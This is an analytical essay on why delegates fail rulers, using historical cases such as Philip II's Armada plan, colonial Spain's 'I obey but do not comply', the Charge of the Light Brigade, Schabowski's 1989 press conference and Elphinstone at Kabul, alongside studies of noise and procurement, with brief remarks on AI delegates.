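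Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, relied on fixed plans. He preferred to govern in writing, according to a review in *Reviews in History*, and his audiences often ended without a decision. From 1585 he had fourteen councils, with overlapping members and duties. AFIO, an association of former American intelligence officers, recommends the historian Geoffrey Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* as a case study of an intelligent ruler who could not delegate meaningful authority and who failed despite having abundant information.

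Philip's plan for invading England in 1588 depended on two commanders meeting. The Duke of Medina Sidonia was to bring a fleet up the English Channel, and the Duke of Parma was to have an army waiting in the Spanish Netherlands for the fleet to escort across. Parma had to know that the fleet was in the Channel about three days before it reached him. Philip would not let his commanders depart from the plan, and trusted God to make up for what human planning could not control. When Medina Sidonia anchored off Calais on 6 August, Parma was not ready, and asking Philip what to do would have taken weeks. The following night, the English sent fireships among the anchored fleet and scattered it.

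Discretion might have helped, since a fleet commander free to change the plan could have looked for somewhere to wait until he heard from Parma. But messengers travelled little faster than the ships they ran ahead of, so each duke would have had to guess at the other's position even if Philip had left them both free to act as they liked. Some Spaniards later suspected Parma of holding back. Reading his goals would have settled whether he had, but it would not have told him when the fleet was coming.

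### "I obey but do not comply"

A Spanish official overseas who received an order that did not suit local conditions could reply, "I obey but do not comply". Phelan traces this formula to the principle in Roman law that a prince cannot will an injustice. The official acknowledged the king's right to command, but took responsibility for delaying the order until the king had heard about facts he might not know.

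The law allowed senior magistrates to do this when an order would cause injustice or social conflict. They had to justify the delay at once to the Council of the Indies, the body in Spain that governed the colonies under the king. The Council could then repeat the order unchanged or amend it. The official could invoke the formula again, and some did, hoping the matter would get lost in the bureaucracy. An official who used it unwisely risked a reprimand, dismissal or prison.

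An epidemic in Mexico between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indian population, whose forced labour helped to feed the Spanish towns. In 1601 and again in 1609, the crown ordered drastic cuts to the labour that colonists could demand from the survivors. The viceroys and the high court in Mexico accepted that the Indians needed relief, but warned that the decrees would cause famine in cities already threatened with hunger. They acknowledged the crown's authority but did not carry out the decrees.

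It is hard to tell from the outcome whether this was loyal. The crown wanted both to protect the Indians and to have a colony that paid for itself. An official who cared about both might have judged famine the greater danger, but one who cared only about the landowners could have written the same letter. The Indians kept working under the old rules while the letters crossed the ocean.

The formula also protected the crown against orders that were wrong from the start. The Council liked uniform rules, and Phelan writes that it sometimes treated the Philippines as if they were another Mexico. Such orders were the ruler's mistakes rather than outdated instructions, but the official in Manila could handle both the same way.

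Whether verified delegates would keep this safeguard depends on what the ruler verified. Delegates verified to obey the latest order would have enforced the decree of 1601, and if the officials were right about the danger, the cities would have starved. Delegates verified to obey the law as a whole could have suspended the decree, because Spanish law allowed them to. But this option exists only where somebody has thought to provide it, and delegates using it would still have to judge what the king would consider an injustice.

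A delegate who shares the ruler's ends would not need a rule. Suppose that enforcing a harmful order does 4 units of harm a month and suspending a sound one does 1. He should then suspend the order if he thinks the chance that it is harmful is more than one in five. The length of the wait for an answer does not affect this choice, because he can report his doubts whether or not he complies, and the harm from either mistake grows with each month. A longer wait does make a wrong choice more harmful, and famine deaths, unlike most delays, are permanent.

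The delegate should also send the report, because the ruler may have known about the danger and accepted it. A delegate who is sure of what the ruler wants could be tempted to skip it, so the formula's requirement to justify every delay would be useful even with perfectly loyal delegates. Verifying delegates' goals would also remove the main reason to restrict the formula's use, which is that officials could block a reform they disliked by suspending it repeatedly.

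### What faster news changed

The telegraph can help test some of this because it cut the delay without directly changing anyone's goals. In 1854 Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general of India, wrote that his government had completed in less than a day an exchange that would once have taken a month. Hill quotes him as saying that the post between Calcutta and Bombay took ten days each way. The gain in the United States was smaller. *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation* finds that the telegraph brought Washington news to families in the Midwest seven days sooner in the 1840s.

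Faster news does not always favor returning decisions to the capital. It reduces the loss from central orders, but it also makes it easier to catch a delegate who is serving himself. With σ² = 1 and *b* = 2, a ruler would grant discretion when τ = 5. If τ fell to 2 and *b* stayed the same, he would take it back, since central orders would then lose only 2. But if faster news also reduced *b* to 1, discretion would lose only 1 and would still be the better choice.

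Mastrorocco and Teso (2023), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, tested these two effects against each other. They used personnel records of the US federal government from 1817 to 1905, excluding the Post Office, and compared counties as new railways shortened the journey to Washington by different amounts. To avoid measuring local growth instead, they controlled for the railways built in each county and its access to markets. Where the journey became shorter, the federal government was more likely to be present, to delegate managerial power to local staff and to keep its employees longer. Counties that gained telegraph connections to Washington between 1845 and 1852 changed in the same ways.

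This suggests that distrust had kept decisions in Washington, since models in which everyone is loyal predict less delegation as communication gets easier. The hiring of Southerners also suggests distrust. The share of federal employees born in the South fell sharply after the Civil War, but it recovered somewhat in counties that the railways connected better to the capital. If distrust was the obstacle, a government that could verify its officials' goals would not have needed to wait for railways before delegating. The telegraph evidence is weaker than the railway evidence, because Mastrorocco and Teso could do less to rule out the possibility that telegraph lines went to places that were already changing. They also measured who held power, not how many mistakes those people made.

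Elsewhere the telegraph may have changed less than people assumed. In *Communicating Empire*, Fletcher (2012) studied Ceylon, which had a telegraph network from 1858. He compared telegrams with the letters and memos that officials sent between London and Ceylon and within the island, and concluded that the telegraph had not transformed the government. Officials used it alongside letters, for limited purposes. Fletcher was testing the usual view, repeated in an opinion piece in The Hindu, that the telegraph gave London firmer control over the British administration of India, and he had expected to find tighter central control and weaker governors in Ceylon too.

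Hill's study of governors' salaries from 1864 to 1911 suggests another reason faster news mattered less than it might have. A ruler who cannot dismiss a bad governor for months could pay high salaries so that the governor has more to lose. Hill finds that London instead relied mainly on giving local settlers a share in overseeing the government, for example through elected assemblies. The settlers could see what the governor was doing without waiting for the post, although they did not always want what London wanted.

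The clearest evidence that fresh information reduces errors comes from trade. According to *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices*, nineteenth-century Chinese grain markets with telegraph access had fewer and smaller price extremes. Their prices responded less to local weather and more to shocks in other connected regions. However, merchants traded for their own profit, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to officials following orders.

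AI delegates on Earth can receive a message almost instantly, so most of the delay would come from the ruler. A human ruler who spends five minutes on each question can answer 96 in an eight-hour day. If the delegates send 1,000 a day, the queue grows by about 900 a day, and so does the wait for an answer. Delegates that work quickly may also change the world quickly, which raises σ². Resetting them to an earlier state would erase what they had learned since. Such a ruler would have to grant wide discretion or let other AI systems answer the questions. Verified goals would make either choice safer, but the systems that answered would still need current information. Hill makes a similar point about the telegraph, which could not correct incompetence because a mistaken governor would send London mistaken reports.

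## Misread instructions

A loyal delegate with the latest news can still misread an order, partly because orders leave things out. Farrell (2004), in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, gives the example of an order to capture a hill. The commander may also want little damage, or want only the air force to take part, but mention neither because he assumes that everyone knows. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann call what he states "explicit intent" and what he expects others to fill in "implicit intent". According to Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, they compare the two to an iceberg, with explicit intent as the small part above the water.

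Longer orders help only a little. Suppose ten things about a battle can each go one of two ways, such as whether a certain bridge is still standing. That makes 1,024 possible situations. If the order covers 20 of them, the delegate has to infer what the commander would want in the other 1,004, and two people who agree about all 20 may disagree about the rest.

Sender and receiver may also understand the same words differently. Farrell studied a 2004 exercise in which military staff from several countries planned an operation together over a computer network. The planning was supposed to be "command-led", but after a day it became clear that the Germans expected the commander to give high-level guidance, the British expected him to take a close part in the planning, and the Americans something in between.

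Orders also have to work in circumstances that their writer did not foresee. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, note that plans made at a distance often do not fit the local situation, so people on the spot must use their understanding of the planner's intent to adapt them. A captain with orders to hold a bridge might hear that the enemy has crossed the river somewhere else, but keep holding the bridge because he wrongly thinks his colonel would still want him to. He has misread the order, whereas a captain who held the bridge because he had not heard about the crossing would be acting on stale information.

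### Shattuck's experiment

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, measured how often officers adapt a plan as their commander would wish. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of his intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their companies' orders, which they briefed back to him.

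The company commanders thought the whole exercise was practice in writing orders. An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the company from carrying out its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the second, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent gave enough guidance for responding to both. He said what he expected each company commander to do, then compared this with what each of them chose.

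Four company commanders in each of four battalions responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the responses (53 per cent) matched their intent. The researchers thought this too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misunderstood the situation and chosen the expected action by luck. In another three, his choice differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander accepted it because the man was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34 per cent. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longest did no visibly better.

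Company commanders whose responses matched first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with the companies beside them. Those whose responses did not match generally ignored the statement. Some stuck to their assigned task even when events elsewhere threatened the battalion's larger goal, a few refused to act until they knew more, and others overlooked information about the enemy in the report. Sometimes the two officers disagreed about the meaning of a standard military term such as "delay".

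Only some of these failures were misreadings. An officer who used his own definition of "delay" misunderstood what his commander wanted, but one who overlooked news of the enemy may have understood the order and shown poor judgment. The 53 per cent includes both kinds of failure. Disloyalty is an unlikely explanation, since nobody had much to gain from spoiling a training exercise, although some officers may have been too lazy to reread the statement of intent.

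Stewart objects that the battalion commanders were judging whether a response matched their own solution, which is a stricter standard than whether it fell within their intent. A colonel who wants to stop the enemy reaching a town may expect a captain to block the road, but also accept it if the captain destroys the bridge. So some of the 15 rejected responses might have been acceptable. Counting the three that were "along the right lines" as well raises the stricter total from 11 to 14, or 44 per cent.

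The sample is also small. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, the 17 matches would be reasonably compatible with true rates from about 36 to 69 per cent. The uncertainty is wider than that because the episodes came from only 16 company commanders and four battalion commanders, and so were not independent. With so few officers, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from longer service. The investigator wrote the situation reports to upset the plan, so the match rate does not apply to orders carried out without surprises.

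None of the later studies closest to Shattuck's repeated his experiment; they measured understanding of intent in other ways. In Farrell's exercise, headquarters staff answered 24 true-or-false questions about their commander's intent and got 70 per cent right. Guessing every answer would get about half right, so a score of 70 per cent is what we would expect if they knew 40 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. Most of the questions were about what the commander had said openly, which should be the easy part of the intent to understand.

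In *Interpreting Commander's Intent* (2007), Thomas, Pierce and colleagues put similar questions to two groups of mostly Singaporean soldiers running a simulated peace operation. One group had email, text chat and face-to-face meetings, while the other also had video conferencing and shared maps. The researchers scored each group on *d′*, which measures how well people tell true statements from false ones and is zero for pure guessing. The group with fewer tools scored 1.35 and the group with more tools scored 0.49. If people favour neither answer, these scores correspond to about 75 and 60 per cent correct.

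This does not show that video conferencing confuses people, because the groups had different commanders and the group with fewer tools had far more experience of peace operations. Its commander had also made one officer responsible for making sure everyone understood his intent. More troubling, the lower-scoring group was not significantly less confident, so its members would have felt no more need to ask for clarification.

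### Passing intent down a hierarchy

A ruler's order usually passes through several delegates. Suppose there are three levels below the ruler, and the delegate at each level has a 53 per cent chance of understanding what the person above him meant. If the levels are independent and nobody checks back, the chance that the intent gets through all three is 0.53³, or about 15 per cent. With Shattuck's stricter figure of 34 per cent, the chance is about 4 per cent.

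Assuming independence is too pessimistic because some orders are easier to understand than others. Suppose half of all orders are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each level, and half are hard, with a 16 per cent chance. The average at one level is still 53 per cent, but about 37 per cent of orders now get through all three levels, almost all of them easy. A hard order gets through only about four times in a thousand, so if the ruler's most important orders are also the hardest to understand, they will almost always fail.

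Assuming that nobody checks back is also too pessimistic. If each delegate explains his plan to his superior, and this corrects half of the misreadings, the success rate at each level rises from 53 to about 77 per cent, and the rate over three levels rises to 45 per cent. Shattuck's company commanders had briefed their orders back, so his 53 per cent already includes one such check. But that check covered the plan as written, and the failures occurred when the plan no longer applied.

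A delegate can also learn what his superior's superior wants. US Army doctrine expects commanders to understand the plan two levels up, so a captain who knows what the brigade is trying to do may notice when his battalion commander has misread the brigade's intent and given an order that conflicts with it.

### The charge of the Light Brigade

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Lord Raglan was commanding the British army at Balaclava from high ground above two valleys separated by a ridge. That morning the Russians had captured several small forts on the ridge, along with the British guns inside them. Raglan ordered his cavalry to advance and take any opportunity to recover the ridge, with support from infantry. Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander, took this to mean that he should wait for the infantry, so he did.

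Then Raglan saw what looked like Russians preparing to drag the captured guns away. He sent a second order, telling the cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and try to prevent the enemy from carrying away the guns. It did not say which guns or where the front was, because both were obvious from Raglan's position. He also seems to have expected Lucan to read it together with the earlier order, which had mentioned the heights.

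Captain Louis Nolan carried the message down to Lucan, who could not see the forts' guns from the valley floor. Lucan asked what he was to attack. By Lucan's account, Nolan waved an arm towards the far end of the northern valley and said that the enemy and the guns were there. A Russian battery stood at that end, with more guns and infantry along both sides. Lucan passed the order to Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade. Cardigan pointed out the batteries ahead and on the flanks, but Lucan replied that they had no choice.

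About 670 men rode down the valley, and roughly 110 died. Nolan rode out in front of the brigade soon after it set off, and a shell killed him. He may have been trying to turn the brigade towards the ridge, but nobody knows. Raglan later blamed Lucan for thinking that he had to attack whatever the risk.

By the substitution test, this was mostly an honest error. Even if Lucan had shared all of Raglan's goals, he could not have seen the guns that Raglan meant. Cardigan questioned Lucan, who had already misread the order, and Lucan questioned Nolan, who may have misunderstood it himself. No question reached Raglan, and sending a rider back up to him would have taken too long for an order marked "immediate".

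Nolan despised Lucan's caution, and Lucan and his brother-in-law Cardigan detested each other. If Lucan stopped questioning Nolan because the captain's manner had hurt his pride, then part of the failure was disloyalty, because an officer who cared only about Raglan's aims would have asked again.

### Schabowski's press conference

By November 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans had left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and crowds were marching in the cities. The party leadership under Egon Krenz decided to let citizens travel to the West if they applied for a visa, which officials would grant quickly. It planned to announce this early on 10 November, so that passport offices could prepare for queues and border guards could receive instructions.

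Günter Schabowski, a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was to hold a live televised press conference on the evening of 9 November. He had missed the discussion of the new rules that afternoon. Krenz gave him the text shortly before it began and told him it would be big news, but did not warn him about the release date. Towards the end, a journalist asked about travel, and Schabowski read out parts of the text. When somebody asked when the rules would take effect, he looked through his papers and said that as far as he knew they took effect immediately, without delay.

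The text did contain the word "immediately", but he missed the instruction to hold the announcement until the next morning. Journalists then misread him. He had read out that people could apply for permission, but many reported only that East Germany was opening its borders. East Berliners heard this on West German television, and thousands went to the crossings, where the guards had no new orders.

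At the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, telephoned his superiors repeatedly. They told him to let the most troublesome people leave and to stamp their papers to bar them from returning. The crowd kept growing, and at about half past eleven he opened the barrier. Other crossings soon opened too, and the government never regained control of the border.

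Schabowski had recently helped to remove the previous leader, Erich Honecker, to try to save the regime. He wanted roughly what Krenz wanted. Even if their goals had matched exactly, he would still have made the honest mistake of going into the press conference with a text he had barely looked at.

It is hard to say how much Schabowski's misreading mattered, because the regime was already failing. The government had resigned on 7 November and the Politburo the next day, although Krenz and Schabowski kept their places in the new Politburo. State planners had warned that just stopping the foreign debt from growing would require cutting living standards by 25 to 30 per cent. Moscow was unwilling to use its troops to keep the party in power. Even if Schabowski had read the text correctly, the rules would have let people leave from the next day.

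The mistake probably changed the date and manner of the collapse more than the outcome. The manner still mattered to the regime, because an orderly opening would have left officials in control of the visas. Krenz had also hoped to trade easier travel for West German money, but after that night he had no travel concessions left to offer. The regime's weakness also helps explain why a single wrong answer did so much damage. A confident government would probably have issued a correction within the hour, and its guards would have turned people away.

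### Stating the purpose

Armies usually try to prevent misreading by telling subordinates the purpose of an order as well as the task, and letting them choose the method. English-speaking armies call this mission command, after the German *Auftragstaktik*. Stewart quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, who thought subordinates had to recognise the object of an order so that they could pursue it even when conditions forced them to act differently. Stewart also retells a story in which a Prussian major excused a tactical mistake by saying he had treated his superior's order as if it came from the king, and Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when not to obey.

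A stated purpose can also help a delegate notice that he has misread the task. In his second order, Raglan said the purpose was to stop the Russians from carrying away the guns. The Russians at the end of the valley were about to fire their guns, not carry them away, so Lucan might have inferred that Raglan meant other guns. Schabowski had less information. If Krenz had told him that the aim was an orderly opening, he would have had a reason to look for a starting date.

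Armies that believe in mission command do not always practise it. Stewart describes a study by the psychologist Gary Klein of 35 statements of intent from US Army exercises. Only eight gave the higher-level goals behind the mission, while more than a third of the content described the plan, which appeared elsewhere in the orders. Klein suspected that the exercises were partly to blame, because they did not simulate the activity of higher headquarters. NDU Press (2018) published a similar complaint that American statements of intent are too wordy and resemble lists of tasks.

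Officers may also disagree about which part of an order to follow when the parts conflict. In a survey of 30 British and 30 American army officers that Stewart cites, over 80 per cent of the British said the higher commander's intent mattered most, and none chose the task. Only 40 per cent of the Americans chose intent, and about 30 per cent chose the task. Two loyal officers could therefore read the same order and do different things. Australia borrowed mission command in the 1990s, but The Forge's *Mission command unfinished business* points out that officers using it still have a legal duty to follow lawful orders.

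Ryan writes in *Initiative and Intent* that subordinates can act well without orders only if they are willing and able, have the authority to decide, and have useful information about what the commander wants. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) includes competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles of mission command. Verified goals would supply the willingness and much of the trust. A ruler would also be readier to grant authority and reveal his real purpose, since he need not fear that a delegate would sell it to an enemy. But verified goals would not supply the ability or the shared understanding.

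Shared understanding takes practice. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) had 166 soldiers in 49 teams discuss imaginary situations with their leaders for about an hour. Each leader asked the soldiers what they would do and why, and explained what he would have wanted. Afterwards the soldiers' answers to a questionnaire were closer to their leader's than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice. It also didn't test whether the soldiers then made better decisions in the field. An AI delegate could go through thousands of such discussions, which might help it interpret ambiguous instructions as long as no later reset erased what it had learned.

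Delegates who know the purpose must also know what other delegates are doing. During Israel's 1956 campaign in Sinai, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders an objective and a deadline and left the rest to them. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture a position. Ryan, drawing on the management writer Peter Senge, argues that energetic and committed people on the spot are not necessarily wise, because they may not see how their actions affect everyone else.

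Even a delegate who understands both the purpose and the wider plan can choose badly. One of Shattuck's company commanders responded to an unexpected situation by moving his unit, but there was not enough time, and the enemy would have caught the company from the side while it was still on the road. He could not have learned how long the move would take from a clearer statement of intent.

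## Poor judgment

A failure is due to poor judgment when the delegate shared the ruler's goal, understood the order and knew enough for a competent person to choose well, but still chose badly. In the loss model, this is *j*. The company commander, for example, knew what his colonel wanted and had the latest report in front of him, but he ordered a move that his unit had no time to finish.

Even the best delegate has some *j*. From the 1940s on, the American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon argued that people who mean to choose well still can't consider every option or work out every consequence in the time they have. He called this bounded rationality. Chess is an example, because both players can see the whole board, know the rules and want to win. The rules determine the best move in every position, but finding it with certainty usually requires following more lines of play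 than any person or machine can. Computers beat every human player, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position.

Simon thought that people cope by "satisficing", which means considering options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. Suppose a staff officer has every map and report he needs, and thinks up plans whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Thinking each one through takes time worth 2 units. His best rule is to accept the first plan worth at least 80, because if he already had a plan worth 80, considering one more would gain him only 2 units on average, the same as the value of the time it took. He will consider five plans on average and choose one worth about 90. A much better plan may exist, but he would expect to lose more in time than he gained by looking for it. If he could think four times as fast, his cut-off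 would rise to 90 and his average plan to 95, which is still short of 100 but by half as much.

Calling the officer's choice poor would be harsh, because nobody working at the same speed could have done better in the time available. A choice is poor when a competent person could have made a better one under the same limits. The ruler bears the loss in either case.

### Is it only missing information?

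One objection is that poor judgment is just ignorance, since a chess player who loses did not know which move was best. Formal theories often take this view. Their ideal reasoner knows everything that follows from what he knows, so only a missing fact can mislead him. This is why all the losses in Groves and Radner's team came from missing information.

But a ruler would deal with the two problems differently. If a governor doesn't know that the river has flooded, somebody who does can write to him. A letter describing the chessboard would not help the player, because he can already see it. The ruler would have to send him the move, which somebody would first have to find.

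The objection is right that the boundary between missing information and poor judgment can shift. Once somebody works out how to estimate a harvest from the size of a barn, the method can go into a manual. A collector who has never seen the manual then lacks information, but one who has read it and still measures the barn badly has poor judgment.

### Same file, different answers

Competent people with the same information and the same aim can still decide differently, so missing information doesn't explain every bad decision. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer took his business to a competitor.

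The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later wrote a book of the same title with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), which collects studies of such disagreement. In one study, an insurance company's executives wrote realistic case files, and its staff assessed them independently without knowing that the researchers wanted to compare their answers. For each pair of employees who had assessed the same file, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average. For example, if one underwriter sets a premium of $8,000 and another $14,000, the difference is about 55 per cent.

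That was in fact the median for underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, and the median for claims adjusters was 43 per cent. The researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The errors don't cancel out across customers, because the company loses business when it quotes too much and loses money on the contract when it quotes too little.

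As in Shattuck's experiment, nobody had much to gain by answering badly, although some employees may have been careless because the customers were invented. The study also could not detect a mistake that every underwriter made, such as charging half the right premium, because their answers would still have agreed.

The evidence from criminal courts is harder to interpret. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) surveyed American federal judges to find out how far their sentences differed and why. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that 208 judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on whether to imprison the offender in only three. In one case the average prison term was just over a year, but one judge proposed 15 years.

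The average sentence was seven years, and the standard deviation between judges on the same case was 3.4 years. If the sentences followed a normal distribution, two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average. About half of the variance arose because some judges were generally harsher than others, and the other half because judges ranked the cases differently. For example, one might be unusually hard on fraud and another on robbery.

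Some of this disagreement was probably about goals. The National Academies' *Research on Sentencing* lists a judge's political orientation and philosophy of sentencing among the things that may affect a sentence. A judge who wants to deter other criminals and a judge who wants to reform the defendant can both reason perfectly and reach different sentences. If the legislature had a definite purpose in mind, then under the substitution test at least one of them would count as disloyal or as having misread the law. But at the time, Congress largely left federal judges to weigh these purposes themselves. The judges also had only written descriptions, and might have agreed more after seeing a real defendant.

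Differences in goals are less likely to explain differences in judgment when one person judges the same thing twice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein cite an experiment in which software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71 per cent on average. A developer might pad his estimates to make his life easier, but that would not explain why they differed so much.

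### Prices in Russian procurement

Experiments like these take place outside normal work, where careless answers have few consequences. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied real decisions, using about 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. They kept to off-the-shelf goods sold through electronic auctions, where an official's only job is to pay as little as possible within the rules. To compare similar goods, they used software to sort the contract descriptions into narrow product categories.

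Each purchase involves an organisation that needs the goods, such as a school or hospital, and an official who runs the auction. If a hospital pays too much, either could be the cause. But officials in the study worked with 5.2 organisations on average, and organisations with 4.8 officials. If the hospital's prices fall when a new official takes over, and prices at a school rise when it hires the old one, the official was probably responsible. If the hospital pays too much whoever runs its auctions, the hospital probably is. In the statistical model, the logarithm of the price is a sum of four parts:

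log price = item and circumstances + official + organisation + unexplained remainder

The method would give wrong results if organisations changed officials when the prices they paid were already moving. Best and colleagues checked about 65,000 changes of official and found no sign of this. Organisations that switched from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best quarter paid 18 per cent less from the time of the change, and those that switched the other way paid more by a similar amount.

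With so many officials, some look good or bad by luck, so the researchers adjusted their estimates for chance. They attribute 21 per cent of the variation in prices for the same item to individual officials and 26 per cent to organisations. Together, the two account for 38 or 39 per cent.

These percentages are ratios of standard deviations. Squaring them gives the more usual measure, the share of the variance, which is about 4 per cent for officials, 7 per cent for organisations and 15 per cent for both together. (The joint figure exceeds the sum because better officials tended to work with better organisations.) The result also depends heavily on the method. An earlier version by Best and colleagues (2018) gave 60 per cent where the published one gives 39. Still, by the published estimate, raising the worst quarter of officials to the level of those at the 75th percentile would save 4.6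 per cent of procurement spending, and doing the same for organisations too would raise the saving to about $10 billion a year.

An official's effect on prices includes anything he brings from one employer to the next, such as skill, laziness or a willingness to take bribes. In one of the auctions, to supply winter boots to an orphanage in Saratov, the official disqualified a firm because its application did not give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids remained, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price. The official may have been a pedant who thought the rules required this, or he may have been protecting a friend's firm.

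Best and colleagues largely leave open how much of the variation is due to corruption. They think it is probably not the main cause, because regional measures of corruption predicted an official's performance very poorly. This is weak evidence, since they had already adjusted prices for differences between regions, and a regional figure is the same for an honest official and a corrupt one in the same town. They also found that officials who paid less had more experience and made fewer mistakes with product names and codes. That looks like skill, although an official might also misname a product to hide the auction from outside bidders. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) separated waste from corruption more fully in Italian procurement.

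### When rules lose their grip

In a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty, the stricter rules and heavier penalties that a ruler might try with unskilled officials work worst on the least able ones. They published it in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), and a version about the US Congress appears in their *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*. The model's officials have policy aims of their own, and they know as much as the politicians about which policies work.

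An official aims at some outcome and misses by a random amount of at most Ω in either direction, with small misses more likely than large ones. The law sets a range of permitted outcomes. The politicians see the outcome but not the aim, so they may punish an official who tried to comply and missed, while one who ignored the law may land inside the range by luck. Let π be the penalty multiplied by the chance that they detect a violation. The argument then runs as follows:

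1. The official would like to aim at his own favourite policy. The further he aims from it, the more he dislikes the result, and at distance *d* each further unit costs him θ*d*, where θ measures how much he cares.
2. Aiming closer to the permitted range makes a violation less likely. But when his misses are widely scattered, a small change of aim alters that chance very little, by at most 1/Ω per unit.
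3. So he gains at most π/Ω from each unit he moves, and stops by the time θ*d* reaches π/Ω. As long as the penalty is not too large relative to Ω, no law can move his aim further than π/(θΩ).

With θ = 1 and π = 4, an official whose Ω is 4 will move up to 1 unit from his favourite policy to obey the law. If Ω is 8, he will move only half a unit. A law that demands more has less effect, and if it demands too much he ignores it, because he would probably break it anyway. Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect. It adds to the efficiency effect, which is the damage the misses do by themselves. The variance of the misses in the model is Ω²/6, so doubling Ω from 4 to 8 raises that loss from about 2.7 to 10.7.

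The compliance effect disappears if the official wants what the ruler wants, because he then aims at the ruler's policy without the threat of a penalty. If his favourite policy is instead 2 units from the ruler's and Ω = 4, the best law brings his aim to within 1 unit, so giving him the ruler's goals would remove a loss of 1. With Ω = 8, the best law brings his aim only to within 1.5 units, so the same change would remove a loss of 2.25. Goal verification is therefore worth more to a ruler whose officials are clumsy, but the ruler would still bear the loss of 10.7.

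Keeping the penalties could also be unfair to loyal officials. If the law allows 2 units either side of the target, an official who aims at the target will still break the law 25 per cent of the time when Ω is 4 and 56 per cent of the time when Ω is 8.

Huber and McCarty's Ω covers corruption, favouritism and absenteeism as well as judgment, and some of this would disappear if the ruler could verify the subordinates too. They predict that politicians pass more laws when officials can carry them out, but their evidence is only suggestive. Congress made about 240 changes to the US Code per two-year term in the decade before the civil service reform of 1883 and about 340 in the decade after. The number passed 1,300 as merit rules spread to most federal jobs. This fits the prediction, but much else changed in those years, and they do not claim to have shown a cause. The 2004 article, *Bureaucratic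 capacity, delegation, and political reform*, adds that politicians with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to reform them.

### Elphinstone at Kabul

In 1841 Lord Auckland, the governor-general of India, gave command of the British army in Kabul to Major-General William Elphinstone, passing over the abler but quarrelsome William Nott. The army was there to support Shah Shuja, whom the British had put back on the Afghan throne. Elphinstone had led a regiment at Waterloo, and there is no good reason to doubt his courage or his loyalty. But he had not fought since, and he was so ill with gout that he could hardly walk.

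On the morning of 2 November 1841, a crowd in Kabul attacked the house of Alexander Burnes, a senior British political officer. Burnes had sent for help, and General Elphinstone had several thousand troops in a camp less than two miles away. Elphinstone discussed what to do, then wrote to Sir William Macnaghten, the chief British envoy, that they must wait and see what the next morning brought. By then Burnes was dead and the riot was becoming a revolt.

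Most of the army's food was in a small fort outside the camp. The fort's garrison asked for reinforcements, and Elphinstone's officers told him how much depended on it. He agreed to send help, changed his mind as others raised objections, and lost the fort within days. Several officers urged him to move the army into the Bala Hissar, the fortress above the city, but he never did. In January 1842, after Afghans had killed Macnaghten at a meeting, Elphinstone led about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers out into the snow under a promise of safe passage. Cold and Afghan attacks destroyed the column within a week. One European, the surgeon William Brydon, reached the British garrison at Jalalabad on 13 January. Others survived as prisoners, and some Indian soldiers and servants turned up later.

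The loss of the food is the clearest example of poor judgment. Elphinstone wanted to save his army, he knew where the food was, and no order prevented him from protecting it. The retreat is harder to judge, because by January the army was close to starving and he had few good choices left.

Much of the story comes from people with reason to be angry. Lady Sale, an officer's wife, was scathing about Elphinstone in the journal she kept through the siege and her captivity. Lieutenant Vincent Eyre wrote his account as a prisoner. Both books came out in 1843, after their release, but Elphinstone had died in captivity in April 1842 and could not reply. Eyre also knew how the siege had ended, which would have made each missed chance look more obvious than it was at the time. Other people had chosen the badly placed camp before Elphinstone arrived. His second-in-command, Brigadier John Shelton, opposed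 the move to the Bala Hissar and barely cooperated with him. If Shelton did so out of contempt for Elphinstone, disloyalty caused some of the failure.

Auckland could have learned that Elphinstone was unfit without knowing his private thoughts. By that autumn Elphinstone had asked to give up the command because of his health, and he was waiting to go home when the revolt began.

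## How much everyday administrative failure was honest error

Elphinstone lost an army largely through poor judgment, but one disaster doesn't show how often loyal delegates fail compared with disloyal ones. To judge how useful it is to verify delegates' goals, a ruler would need to know what share of all failures were honest errors.

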